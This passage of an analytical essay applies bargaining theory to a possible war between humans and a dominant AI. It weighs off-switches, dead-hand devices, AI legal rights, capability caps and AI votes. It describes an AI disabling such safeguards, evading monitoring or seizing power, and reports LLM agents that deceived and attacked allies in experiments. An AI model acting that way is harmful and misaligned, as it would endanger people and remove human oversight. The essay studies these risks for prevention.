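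Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) argue in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* that a threat works only if the target also believes that giving in will spare it, because a target that expects the same punishment either way has no reason to comply.

A reputation for resistance would still be of little use to humans once a dominant AI had defeated them. The reputation argument applies better to an AI that is strong but not yet dominant, or to one that threatens only limited punishment if humans refuse a small demand. Humans might then refuse even a minor concession because they expected the AI to demand more later.

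Sechser's main example is the Winter War between the Soviet Union and Finland. Besides the islands that Finland refused to give up, Stalin wanted a naval base at Hanko, the use of Finnish ports and a new border further from Leningrad, and he expected to win easily. After more than three months of fighting, the Finns gave up more territory than he had first demanded. But although the Soviet Union was far stronger, the war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers and destroyed thousands of aircraft and tanks. Stalin had underestimated these losses, and an AI with no experience of war could make the same mistake.

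Some demands leave the weaker side too little to survive on. *Coercion, Survival, and War* (Haun 2015) examines thirty crises between the United States and weak states since the Second World War, and attributes failed threats to the weak states' fear for their survival. This resembles the survival floor in the bargaining model, although a government can fall while its people live on. Haun also asks why American leaders knowingly made such demands, and suggests that they wanted a refusal to justify going to war, which would reduce the diplomatic and political damage. A dominant AI with no allies or voters to persuade would have less need for such a justification.

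We can't infer from Sechser's data how often a weak state would resist an opponent that was certain to win. The data include only explicit threats, so they leave out cases in which a weak state gave in before anyone threatened it, which are probably more common when the difference in strength is very large. Also, many states that outspend their target are still far from certain to win.

The data also include failed threats that did not lead to war, although a refusal does in the model. Sechser counts partial compliance as failure, and some states that made threats did nothing after the target refused. In 1979, for instance, Iran rejected American demands to release the hostages it held in Tehran. It freed them in 1981, after the threat of force had faded.

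Threats seem to work better when backed by a show of strength. Targets complied with half of the threats that came with troop movements or other military demonstrations, but with only an eighth of the others. States may be more willing to stage a demonstration when they are serious about fighting, so the demonstrations may not explain the whole difference.

### Can force be too cheap to make a good threat?

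The political scientist Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain gives a different explanation for America's failures in *Cheap Threats* (2016). Sechser's review, *Costly Signals, Coercion, and the Use of Force in U.S. Foreign Policy*, summarizes her argument and evidence. Towards the end of the Cold War, the United States began to reduce its losses from using force. It relied more on volunteers, contractors, allies, precise air strikes and drones, and borrowed to pay for its wars instead of raising taxes.

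Chamberlain argues that this made American threats less effective. A threat shows resolve if making it involves sacrifice or risk, as mobilising an army does, but it reveals much less if it involves little of either. The target may believe that the United States will drop some bombs, but doubt that it will keep fighting until it gets what it wants. Making force easier to use could then lead to more fighting, because the United States would have to carry out threats that might once have been enough by themselves.

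As evidence, Chamberlain compares how often American threats succeeded during and after the Cold War. The success rate fell from 55% to 25%, but with only 11 cases in the first period and 8 in the second, a difference that large could easily arise by chance.

Sechser also disputes three of the Cold War successes:

- In 1953, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles supposedly threatened China with nuclear weapons to end the Korean War. There is no evidence that the threat reached China, which in any case made no concession that it had not already accepted.
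- In 1970, American ships sailed to the Mediterranean while Syrian tanks were invading Jordan. Their purpose was to keep the Soviet Union out, and mechanical breakdowns and Jordanian resistance stopped the tanks.
- In 1972, the United States bombed Hanoi and Haiphong before North Vietnam signed a peace agreement. North Vietnam had accepted almost the same terms three months earlier, and the United States had to carry out its threat.

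Sechser accepts that these three cases are ambiguous, but counting them all as failures would lower the Cold War success rate to 27% and remove nearly all of the difference that Chamberlain found between it and the later rate.

The theory also has a problem. If a state can fight at almost no cost, its opponents have little reason to doubt that it will. Sechser thinks force was too costly for the United States, not too cheap. Air strikes cost it little, but occupying a country and replacing its government cost it a lot. In 2011, President Obama publicly ruled out sending ground troops to Libya, so its ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, knew how far the United States would go.

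Humans would have no reason to doubt that an AI would keep fighting if they knew it could win the whole war with little loss to itself. An AI that could shut down a power grid with little loss but could not control territory would be in a position more like America's in Libya. Humans might hold out in the hope that it could do nothing worse.

Armed drones are perhaps the clearest modern example of force that costs the attacker little. Sechser cites Amy Zegart's argument that drones make American threats more believable because the United States can keep using them at little cost. Her argument contradicts Chamberlain's and fits the bargaining model better, but it concerns whether targets believe threats, not how often states use force.

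On that second point, the record suggests that a state can end up using force more often when it can do so at little loss to itself. Between 2004 and 2018, the United States carried out more than 400 drone strikes in Pakistan, a country it was not at war with and was unwilling to invade. We can't know how many of these attacks it would have made with piloted aircraft or soldiers. The strikes also resemble policing more than a war over resources, because the United States was not trying to divide anything with the armed groups it targeted. An AI that wanted to stop people building a rival might similarly use force against particular laboratories or people, without fighting humanity as a whole.

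### Chimpanzees and safe attacks

Chimpanzees sometimes kill members of neighbouring communities. Under the imbalance-of-power hypothesis, they do so when they outnumber a victim enough to run little risk of injury, and they gain by weakening a rival for food, territory or mates.

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal Aggression in Pan Is Better Explained by Adaptive Strategies than Human Impacts*, gathered five decades of records from 18 chimpanzee communities and 4 bonobo communities. They counted 152 killings by chimpanzees, of which researchers had observed 58 and inferred or suspected the rest. Two-thirds of the killings were between communities, and the attackers typically outnumbered their victims by eight to one. Killing rates were unrelated to how much humans had disturbed the animals.

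The eight-to-one ratio does not measure how often chimpanzees met a lone neighbour without attacking it. An earlier field experiment by Michael Wilson, Marc Hauser and Richard Wrangham comes closer to testing this. They played the call of a single unfamiliar male to groups of chimpanzees in Uganda. Groups with three or more males called back loudly and approached the loudspeaker together. Smaller groups usually stayed silent and approached less often.

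Attacking can also benefit the attacker. At Ngogo in Uganda, a large chimpanzee community killed many of its neighbours over ten years and then expanded its territory by about a fifth, mostly into the area where the killings had taken place.

This is some of the best evidence that animals attack more readily when it is safe, but we can learn little from it about whether they would have preferred a deal. A chimpanzee can't offer its neighbours some fruit trees in return for being left alone, or promise to stay away from theirs. Humans and an AI could at least discuss terms. The comparison is closer if the AI would not believe any human promise, such as a promise never to build a rival. Like the chimpanzees, it would then have to choose between attacking while it was safe and leaving a possible competitor in place.

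A low risk to the attacker does not by itself lead animals to kill, though. Bonobos are close relatives of chimpanzees and also live in groups, but Wilson and colleagues found only one suspected killing among them. The study covered far fewer bonobo communities than chimpanzee communities, so the true difference may be smaller than it appears. The difference still suggests that what an animal wants matters as well as what it can do safely.

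### Bargaining in the laboratory

Experimenters can vary strength while keeping everything else the same, which historians cannot do. In *Balance of power and the propensity of conflict* (2015, published in a journal in 2017), Herbst, Konrad and Morath had pairs of students in Munich bargain over a prize of 549 points, worth about €11. If they failed to agree, they fought for it by buying units of effort, and each player's chance of winning equaled their share of the total effort. The winner took the whole prize, but neither player got back what they had spent.

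Herbst and colleagues made one player stronger by charging that player less for each unit of effort. A unit cost the stronger player 4 points and the weaker player 5 in the nearly equal version, and 2 and 7 in the unequal version. The 288 participants each played 30 rounds, with partners and roles changing at random.

In half of the sessions, the players could only accept or reject a split the experimenters proposed. The split matched their strength, at 305 to 244 points in the nearly equal version and 427 to 122 in the unequal one. In the other half, both players demanded a share at the same time, and they fought if their demands added up to more than the prize. The first two rows of the table show, in the bargaining model's terms, what theory predicts if both players choose their effort well.

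| | Nearly equal | Unequal |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger player's chance of winning | 56% | 78% |
| Cost of fighting to each player, as a share of the prize | 25% | 17% |
| Fights when players judged a proposed split | 33.6% | 35.9% |
| Fights when players named their own shares | 26.9% | 53.2% |

Players who cared only about money would have accepted every proposed split, because each one left both players better off than fighting would. About a third of the pairs fought anyway, and inequality made no significant difference. When players had to choose their own demands, inequality doubled the number of fights.

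Part of the reason is that equal players have an obvious compromise, an even split. In the nearly equal version, 67% of demands were for half of the prize, compared with 13% in the unequal one. Without an obvious compromise, players often asked for too much. But this can't be the whole explanation, because inequality still led to more fighting when the experimenters suggested a split that the players were free to ignore.

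The weaker players caused most of the fights over proposed splits. In the unequal version, they rejected 32.9% of offers, while the stronger players rejected 8.6%. A weaker player could expect only about 27 points from fighting, but often turned down offers of 122. Herbst and colleagues suggest that these players disliked ending up behind and fought for a small chance of coming out ahead. Biologists call a similar pattern in animals the "desperado effect". The players' behavior violates Fearon's assumption that neither side prefers risk, and it occurred even though nobody's survival was at stake.

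The stronger players also resisted terms that did not reflect their strength. When Herbst and colleagues offered the 305–244 split to very unequal players, the stronger ones rejected it 45.4% of the time. Weaker players rejected the 427–122 split 61.8% of the time when the two sides were nearly equal. As in Powell's model, peace was more likely when the division matched the balance of power.

When unequal players agreed on their own shares, the stronger one averaged 312 points and the weaker one 178. Stronger players who fought averaged about 319, so on average they gained nothing by making peace. Weaker players who fought ended up with less than 3 points, so they had the most to lose from a fight, as humans would against an AI. This did not reliably make them give in.

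The weaker side in this experiment was human, as it would be in a conflict with AI, so the results for weaker players are the most relevant. They suggest that some people will reject a humiliating offer even when they would do better to accept it. But a refusal cost them only a couple of euros, and people would probably think harder if they could die for refusing. The weaker players' rejection rate also fell to about 20% with practice, though humans would not get thirty attempts at bargaining with a dominant AI.

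The stronger players were human too, and an AI might not share their sense of fairness. They were also far from dominant, since they could expect to lose more than one fight in five and fighting cost them about a sixth of the prize. The experiment therefore covers the range where the model already predicts a serious risk of war. It doesn't show whether that risk would fall again as the stronger side's victory became nearly certain.

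### Experiments with AI agents

Researchers have begun to test AI agents based on large language models in similar situations. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), groups of four agents drew on a shared resource for twelve rounds, following an earlier experiment with people. Some agents could act before others or had greater rights to take from it. The paper concludes that the models' cooperation is fragile and does not carry over from equal groups to unequal ones.

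A privileged agent could take more without defeating anyone, and the others could not talk to it, punish it or unite against it. In the bargaining model, this resembles an AI that can take resources without a war. The result suggests that models' good behaviour among equals is weak evidence of how they would treat someone who could not stop them.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) made agents unequal in another way, by varying how much each valued what they were competing for. When the difference was small, the agents refrained from the moves with the highest short-term reward, but when it was large, they switched abruptly to selfish play. They also built trust through mutual concessions, but it collapsed as the end of the game approached. Neither agent was better at fighting than the other, so the switch shows that inequality can disrupt cooperation, but not that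 unequal strength does.

In *Human Values Matter* (2026), agents lived in a simulated town where they could form alliances, merge factories or attack one another. The paper includes logs from an agent given a desire for power. In one log, the agent picked out two others as "prime targets" because they had little cash, proposed an alliance to one of them, and then attacked that agent. In another, it invited an agent to join an attack on a third, but attacked the agent it had invited.

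Barnett's argument that the weak are not worth attacking did not hold for this agent, which treated weakness as an opportunity. But the researchers chose these few logs to illustrate how a desire for power can lead to attacks and deception, so the logs can't show how often agents behave this way. The logs are also better evidence of the agent's goals than of the cost of fighting, since the agent had been told to value power.

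A more direct test of the bargaining model would keep the agents' goals the same and vary only how much the stronger agent loses by attacking. The stronger agent would need to be able to trade, make demands and take things by force, and the weaker one would need to be able to surrender. The model predicts that the weak can secure peace by capitulating. That prediction would be in doubt if attacks became more common as the stronger agent's losses shrank, even against agents that had offered to give up everything.

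## What could keep the peace stable?

An AI does better by keeping the peace than by fighting as long as

cost of peace < (1 − p) + a + g.

To prevent a war, a measure has to reduce what the AI gives up by keeping the peace, or increase its chance of defeat, its losses from fighting or the value it gets from human work. Several proposals would do one of these things while humans were still strong, but they might stop working as p, the AI's probability of winning, approached 1.

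### Keeping war costly

Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead hand", a device that would cripple the world's production of advanced AI chips in an emergency such as an AI attack. The name comes from a Russian system that could launch nuclear weapons even if an enemy had killed the country's leaders. Salib and Goldstein think the device could hurt an AI badly but people only modestly, because most ordinary computing doesn't need cutting-edge AI chips. In the model, it would raise a by more than it raised h.

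At p = 0.99 and a = 0.01, humans can keep at most 2%. If they need 5% to survive, the device has to raise the AI's expected loss by 3% of everything at stake. A device that destroyed 10% of the total would do this if it had a 30% chance of working. If the AI could reduce that chance to 10%, perhaps by finding the trigger, humans could keep only 3%.

The AI could also rebuild the chip factories. Suppose this took five years, and the AI could do nothing useful in the meantime. It would lose about 5% of the value of its future if it discounted the future by 1% a year, but only 0.05% if it discounted by 0.01% a year, so the delay would hardly deter a very patient AI. The loss would be smaller still if the AI could keep using the chips it already had.

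Destroying the factories after a defeat would gain humans nothing, so the AI might doubt that they would do it. A device that automatically destroys the factories would remove this doubt because nobody would have to decide. But the AI also has to know that the device exists and works, and convincing evidence of this could help the AI disable it.

Even a reliable device may not get humans better terms. It raises the most they can keep, but an AI that can dictate terms could still leave them with less than that. If the AI demanded everything and humans expected to lose 0.2 by fighting, they would surrender, and the device would never go off. Humans could build it to go off if they surrendered too much, but then it would also threaten them whenever they made a large concession.

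An off-switch would instead lower p, the AI's chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein point out that it would not have to be perfect. If it had a 5% chance of stopping an attack, p would fall from 0.99 to about 0.94, and humans could keep up to 7%. But people could also use the switch on an AI that had done nothing, which gives the AI the motive for fighting that Saklakov modelled.

A device that responds only to an attack mostly avoids this problem, though it could go off by mistake. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance of this each year, and a false alarm would destroy 10% of everything. Valued today, the AI's expected loss is

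10% × 0.001 / (1 − 0.999δ).

At δ = 0.99 per year, this adds about 0.9% to the cost of peace, less than the 3% that the device adds to the AI's cost of fighting. At δ = 0.999, this adds 5%, which is more than 3%, so the device gives the AI more reason to attack than it had before.

### One law for humans and AIs

If other AIs punished an attack on humans, humans would not have to do so themselves. Barnett expects AIs with different goals to trade, compromise and live under shared laws. Resistance from other AIs would lower p for any AI that attacked humans, and their penalties would raise a.

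Barnett gives several reasons why AIs would protect human property. They would inherit human laws and customs, and robbing humans would be as unpopular as robbing the elderly is today, even though many old people couldn't defend themselves. Theft would also weaken the rule of law, which AIs would need for their own long-term plans. And each AI would become outdated as better ones appeared, so it would have a reason to oppose robbing those who had fallen behind.

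Robin Hanson had made a similar argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). People choosing a country to retire to look for friends, low prices and safety from theft, and care much less about the values of the people who live there. Humans who can no longer compete with robots would, like those retirees, need others to respect their property. Hanson thought they could prosper for a long time if the robots used the same law among themselves as with humans. Robots could not easily discard a law they also needed for dealing with each other.

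Suppose AIs own 98% of everything and humans own 2%. The AIs could increase their holdings by about 2% by taking the human share, but they might then trust each other less. If the extra guards, disputes and lost trade cost them more than about 2% of their output, they would be worse off. A small human share could therefore be fairly safe, provided that robbing humans would make AIs less secure.

A shared interest in secure property might not protect humans, because AIs could agree to take property only from humans. That rule would not threaten any AI, since none would have to fear becoming human. Barnett's comparison with the elderly has the same weakness. Young people who respect pensions expect to be old one day, but an AI that expects to become obsolete wants a rule that protects obsolete AIs, and that rule need not cover humans.

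A commenter on Barnett's outline pointed out that those who control the means of force have very often taken other people's property or taxed it heavily. They have also been able to single out one group, as Henry VIII did when he began closing England's monasteries and taking their land in the 1530s. The Crown sold much of the land to other landowners, who then had a reason to support the seizure.

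Salib and Goldstein cite the Portuguese Inquisition, which pursued rich merchants of Jewish descent and used their confiscated wealth to find more victims. Lenders could not recover money from imprisoned merchants, so foreigners became reluctant to trade with the Portuguese. This supports Barnett's claim that robbing one group does wider damage, but the damage did not make the Inquisition stop.

Barnett's argument also works only if AIs remain divided. Barnett notes that one party rarely holds more than 80% of the power or wealth among people, countries or companies, and expects the same of AIs. The commenter who had raised the seizure of property suggested comparing species instead. Humans hold nearly all the power among species, so the forecast depends on whether AIs will be more like new companies or a new species.

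Barnett expects that if AIs did learn to act as one, it would happen gradually, giving people time to notice and respond. The commenter answered that people noticed climate change long ago and have still found it hard to stop. Goldstein suggests making unity harder from the start by building AIs on very different designs and giving them rights within existing countries, so that they identify with those countries rather than with a government of their own.

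A reader of Hanson's post asked why people who could build robots that valued obeying the law would not give them other good values too. There is a good answer as long as humans or rival AIs can enforce the law, because an AI may then obey it whatever its values are. Once nobody can enforce the law against a dominant AI or a group of AIs acting together, they will obey it only if they want to. Their makers then have to build in respect for the law, just as they would any other value.

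### Legal rights for AIs

Salib and Goldstein think current law makes war more likely. An AI is its company's property, so the company may delete or retrain it, and the courts and police would take the company's side. They model this as a game in which each side either attacks the other or leaves it alone. A human attack can mean shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. In each cell, the AI's payoff comes first.

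| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If humans attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking, whatever humans do, and the same is true for humans. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although both could have had 3,000 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, much like the one Fearon's gunslingers face.

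The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their ranking matters. If striking first brought less than 3,000, peace could last once each side expected it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games might describe the situation, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

One response would be to give AIs a right not to be deleted or have their goals changed, while still letting companies put them to work. Suppose an AI that obeys under these terms gets 1,500 and humans get 3,500. The AI then does better by obeying than by fighting, which would get it 1,000, and humans do better by exploiting the AI than by leaving it alone, which would get them 3,000. The peace depends on humans continuing to exploit the AI, because if they left it alone, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

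This solution is also fragile. If attacking a side that held back were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the original game would still be a prisoner's dilemma, but humans would have only 3,999 to share with an obedient AI. The AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer exploiting it, so no division satisfies both. Humans also lose whatever they give the AI, which makes the AI doubt that they will keep respecting its rights.

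### From a promise of peace to ordinary trade

Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AIs some rights that companies already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damage. A contract not to start a war would be useless because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it. But courts could enforce small contracts, such as one to trade computing time for a new vaccine.

In the article's example, each side gets 3 if both complete an exchange. Without a court, a buyer who takes the goods and doesn't pay gets 5 and the seller gets nothing. Sellers expect this, so they don't trade, and each side gets 1. If a court can award damages, cheating brings only 2, and both do better by keeping the contract.

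A single exchange is worth far less than a successful attack, but the two sides can trade many times. After 1,667 exchanges, each has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from attacking a peaceful opponent. The game then looks like this:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI trades | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

In the bargaining model, trade raises g, the value of human work to the AI. Legal rights for the AI could also lower the cost of peace, since an AI that can sue people for damaging it has less to fear from them.

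This calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would only increase the number of exchanges needed. But if the AI discounts by a factor δ from one exchange to the next, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is lower, no number of exchanges is enough. With one exchange a day, the AI can discount the future by as much as 20% a year and still prefer trade, but with one a month the limit is about 0.7%.

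The article also treats victory as a one-time gain, although an AI that had seized everything could keep using it. Suppose victory brought 5,000 at once and 2 in every later period. The AI would then prefer trade only if it were more patient, with δ above 0.9998. If victory brought 3 or more in every later period, the AI would never prefer trade. The same limit applied to Thompson's taxing AI.

Peace would also be unstable if both sides knew which exchange would be their last, because each would gain more by attacking than by completing it. Expecting this, each would want to attack one exchange earlier, and so on back to the first. Salib and Goldstein therefore assume that trade has no fixed end. But if both the AI and humans could predict when the AI would no longer need human work, the peace might break down well before that date.

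Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side has to trust the other. If the AI expects humans to attack, it does better by attacking too. If trade is worth 6,000 to the AI in total, it will trade only if it thinks a human attack is less than 50% likely. That threshold rises to 83% if trade is worth 10,000 and falls to 9% if trade is worth 5,100. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, before AIs are dangerous, partly to show that humans intend to trade.

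### How dependence changes the game

A later extension of the game, posted as a draft on a forum in 2025, models an economy in which the AI and humans already depend on each other. In one version, the AI manages supply chains and helps run power grids, but could do without people. It gets 4,000 by attacking peaceful humans and 3,500 if both sides hold back, so it attacks. In the other version, it needs people to maintain its data centres and extract raw materials. It then gets 3,000 by attacking and 4,000 from peace.

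Both peace and war are possible in the second version. The AI holds back only if it thinks a human attack is less than 67% likely, and humans hold back only if they think an AI attack is less than 80% likely. The AI's restraint also depends on its need for human workers. If robots could maintain the data centres and work the mines, its payoff from attacking could rise above 4,000, and it would again have a reason to attack.

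Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can make people more peaceful. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one side have seized everything while losing almost nothing.

### Where rights stop helping

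If the first candidate for rights were an AI that could defeat humanity while losing almost nothing and needed nothing from humans, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." In the bargaining model, humans might still survive by surrendering, but rights would do little to improve the terms, because a court cannot enforce rights against an AI that can overpower it.

Below that level, rights could make AIs more dangerous by helping them get rich. An AI with roughly human-level power could spend its income on chips, weapons or political influence, and attack once it no longer needed humans. Salib and Goldstein reply that such an AI would attack anyway without rights, so granting it rights would at worst postpone the war. Their reply assumes that humans and the AI are in a prisoner's dilemma. If humans could have kept the AI under control without granting it rights, postponing the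 war would have given it time to become dominant.

The article therefore pairs rights with duties. AIs would be barred from buying weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. They would have to report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how much closer an offence had brought the AI to escaping human control, even if it had not yet harmed anyone. Salib and Goldstein also advise against giving AIs rights to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private.

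Giving an AI rights makes these duties easier to enforce, because a court can then take away its money or contracts if it breaks a rule. An AI that expects humans to delete it has little to lose by breaking one. But as the AI becomes harder to punish, the threat of a fine deters it less, and an attempt to escape control becomes more likely to succeed.

### Capping the gap in power

Goldstein proposes limiting how fast AI capabilities grow and preventing AIs from improving other AIs. In the model, this slows the rise in p. A slower rise gives humans less reason to start a preventive war, but it does not guarantee them good terms. In Fearon's model of gradual concessions, one side can lose everything through steps that are each too small to fight over. To protect humans permanently, a limit on capabilities would have to stop p from rising, at least until humans had another way to protect themselves.

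OpenAI made a related proposal on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how intelligent a superintelligence may become relative to people. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman argued that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it far exceeded their understanding.

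The proposal followed a 22 November essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The essay, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, recommends comparing models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions. On OpenAI's main test set, the logarithm of perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and has since dropped below 0.8. Pachocki argues that new and unexpected abilities have appeared as perplexity has fallen, so it should remain useful when today's tests have become too easy.

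Pachocki also acknowledged several weaknesses, which Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists. Developers use different test data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any practical task, and it misses the large gains models make by reasoning step by step. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, so small improvements near that limit might bring large increases in ability.

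Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, replied on 4 December that perplexity would not be enough to contain the risks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives figures for several OpenAI models, with pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity) in the first column and scores on a broad index of capability in the second.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
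| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. The difference comes largely from reinforcement learning, in which developers take a model that has learned to predict text and reward it for completing tasks. Kaplan warned that developers could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on reinforcement learning. If they designed the rewards badly, models could learn to chase high scores or pursue goals that nobody intended.

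Kaplan would combine several checks instead. Developers would test finished models, measure how well they can evade monitoring, and track how much AI speeds up AI research. They would also let outside auditors work inside their companies, and wait before using a new model to build its successor. We can learn more about p by testing whether a model can evade monitoring than by measuring how well it predicts text.

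But none of these checks directly measures p, the AI's chance of winning, which also depends on how many copies are running, what machines they control and whether they act together. A million copies of a model within the limit could be dominant even if each copy were no more capable than a person. A cap would therefore have to cover the number of copies and their access to weapons and infrastructure, as well as their intelligence.

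Humans could also narrow the gap with AI by becoming more capable. Salib and Goldstein suggest investing in defences and perhaps in devices that connect brains to computers. Altman's limits also allow AI to advance as people do. This would help only if human abilities improved about as fast as AI, which seems unlikely without a cap on AI, since developers can replace a model in months.

A cap also has to bind every developer that could build a dominant AI. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September, even though this hurt its competitive position and it did not know whether its rivals followed similar standards. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what governments would do. A developer that broke the limits could gain a large advantage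 over the rest, so developers would be most tempted to break a voluntary agreement just as dominance came within reach.

### Limited war and shared government

Besides better tests of AI capabilities, Goldstein suggests ways to limit a war if one begins. Human enemies have sometimes observed conventions such as sparing civilians, stopping at a river or not using poison gas. Each side expects the other to comply and would lose something if the convention broke down. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory for humans to spare in return.

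Goldstein's remedies would make the two sides more alike. Humans could give AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that fighting could centre on its borders. They could also publish a "price list" that matched each human city to a group of AI data centres. An AI that destroyed a city would then expect to lose those data centres, which raises *a*. The threat works only if the AI needs the data centres and can't protect them. An AI with copies elsewhere might accept the loss.

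Political rights could make peace more attractive to AIs by giving them a way to change laws without fighting. Goldstein points out that democracies almost never go to war with each other and suggests admitting AIs to existing democracies or creating a democratic AI state. Democracies may avoid fighting each other partly because their voters suffer in a war, and AIs might not suffer in the same way.

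Deciding how many votes an AI should have is also hard. If every copy had one, AIs could outvote humans by copying themselves. If AIs had few votes but held most of the real power, they might have reason to overturn the system. Powell found that peace was safest when each side's share matched its strength, and a constitution that followed this rule would gradually transfer control to the AIs.

Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on whether AIs should have the vote. They note that foreign companies cannot vote but still own property safely in many countries, partly because a government that taxed them too heavily would lose their business. Humans under a dominant AI could rely on the same protection only if the AI valued trade with them.

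### What could outlast dominance

The table shows what each proposal changes and what would make it fail.

| Measure | Effect in the model | It fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Device that destroys resources | Raises a | The AI can disable it or quickly replace what it destroys |
| Off-switch | Lowers p, but can raise the cost of peace | The AI runs where humans can't reach it |
| One law for many AIs | Lowers p and raises a for each AI | AIs unite, or agree to leave humans out |
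| Contract and property rights | Raise g and can lower the cost of peace | Human work is worth less than the resources people use |
| Cap on capability | Holds p down | Someone breaks it and nobody can stop them |
| Votes for AIs | Lower the cost of peace | AIs have enough power to ignore the result |

A reliable off-switch or a cap that holds can prevent an AI from becoming dominant. Neither can restrain an AI that is already dominant, because humans could no longer use the switch or enforce the cap. A device that threatens to destroy resources the AI wants could remain a deterrent for longer, since the AI might be sure of winning and still be unable to protect everything it wanted. The device's makers would have to keep improving it as the AI learned to defend or replace those resources.

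Trade could also outlast dominance, but only for people whose work the AI still needed, and only until robots could replace them.

Competition between AIs could last much longer if several remained about equally strong, with none dominant on its own. Humans might then be able to move to whichever AI treated them best, as in Thompson's model, or live under laws that the AIs enforced against each other. The danger is that the AIs might agree to divide what humans owned, and humans could do little to prevent it.

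The AI's own goals are the only protection that does not depend on anyone else's strength. If the AI would lose almost nothing by sparing humans, it might spare them even if it cared about them only slightly, but giving them a good life could require the much closer alignment that Mohseni calculated. People would have to build in those goals while they could still test and correct the AI, and a cap could give them more time to do so. An AI trained to keep its promises might also keep them after humans had lost the power to punish it.
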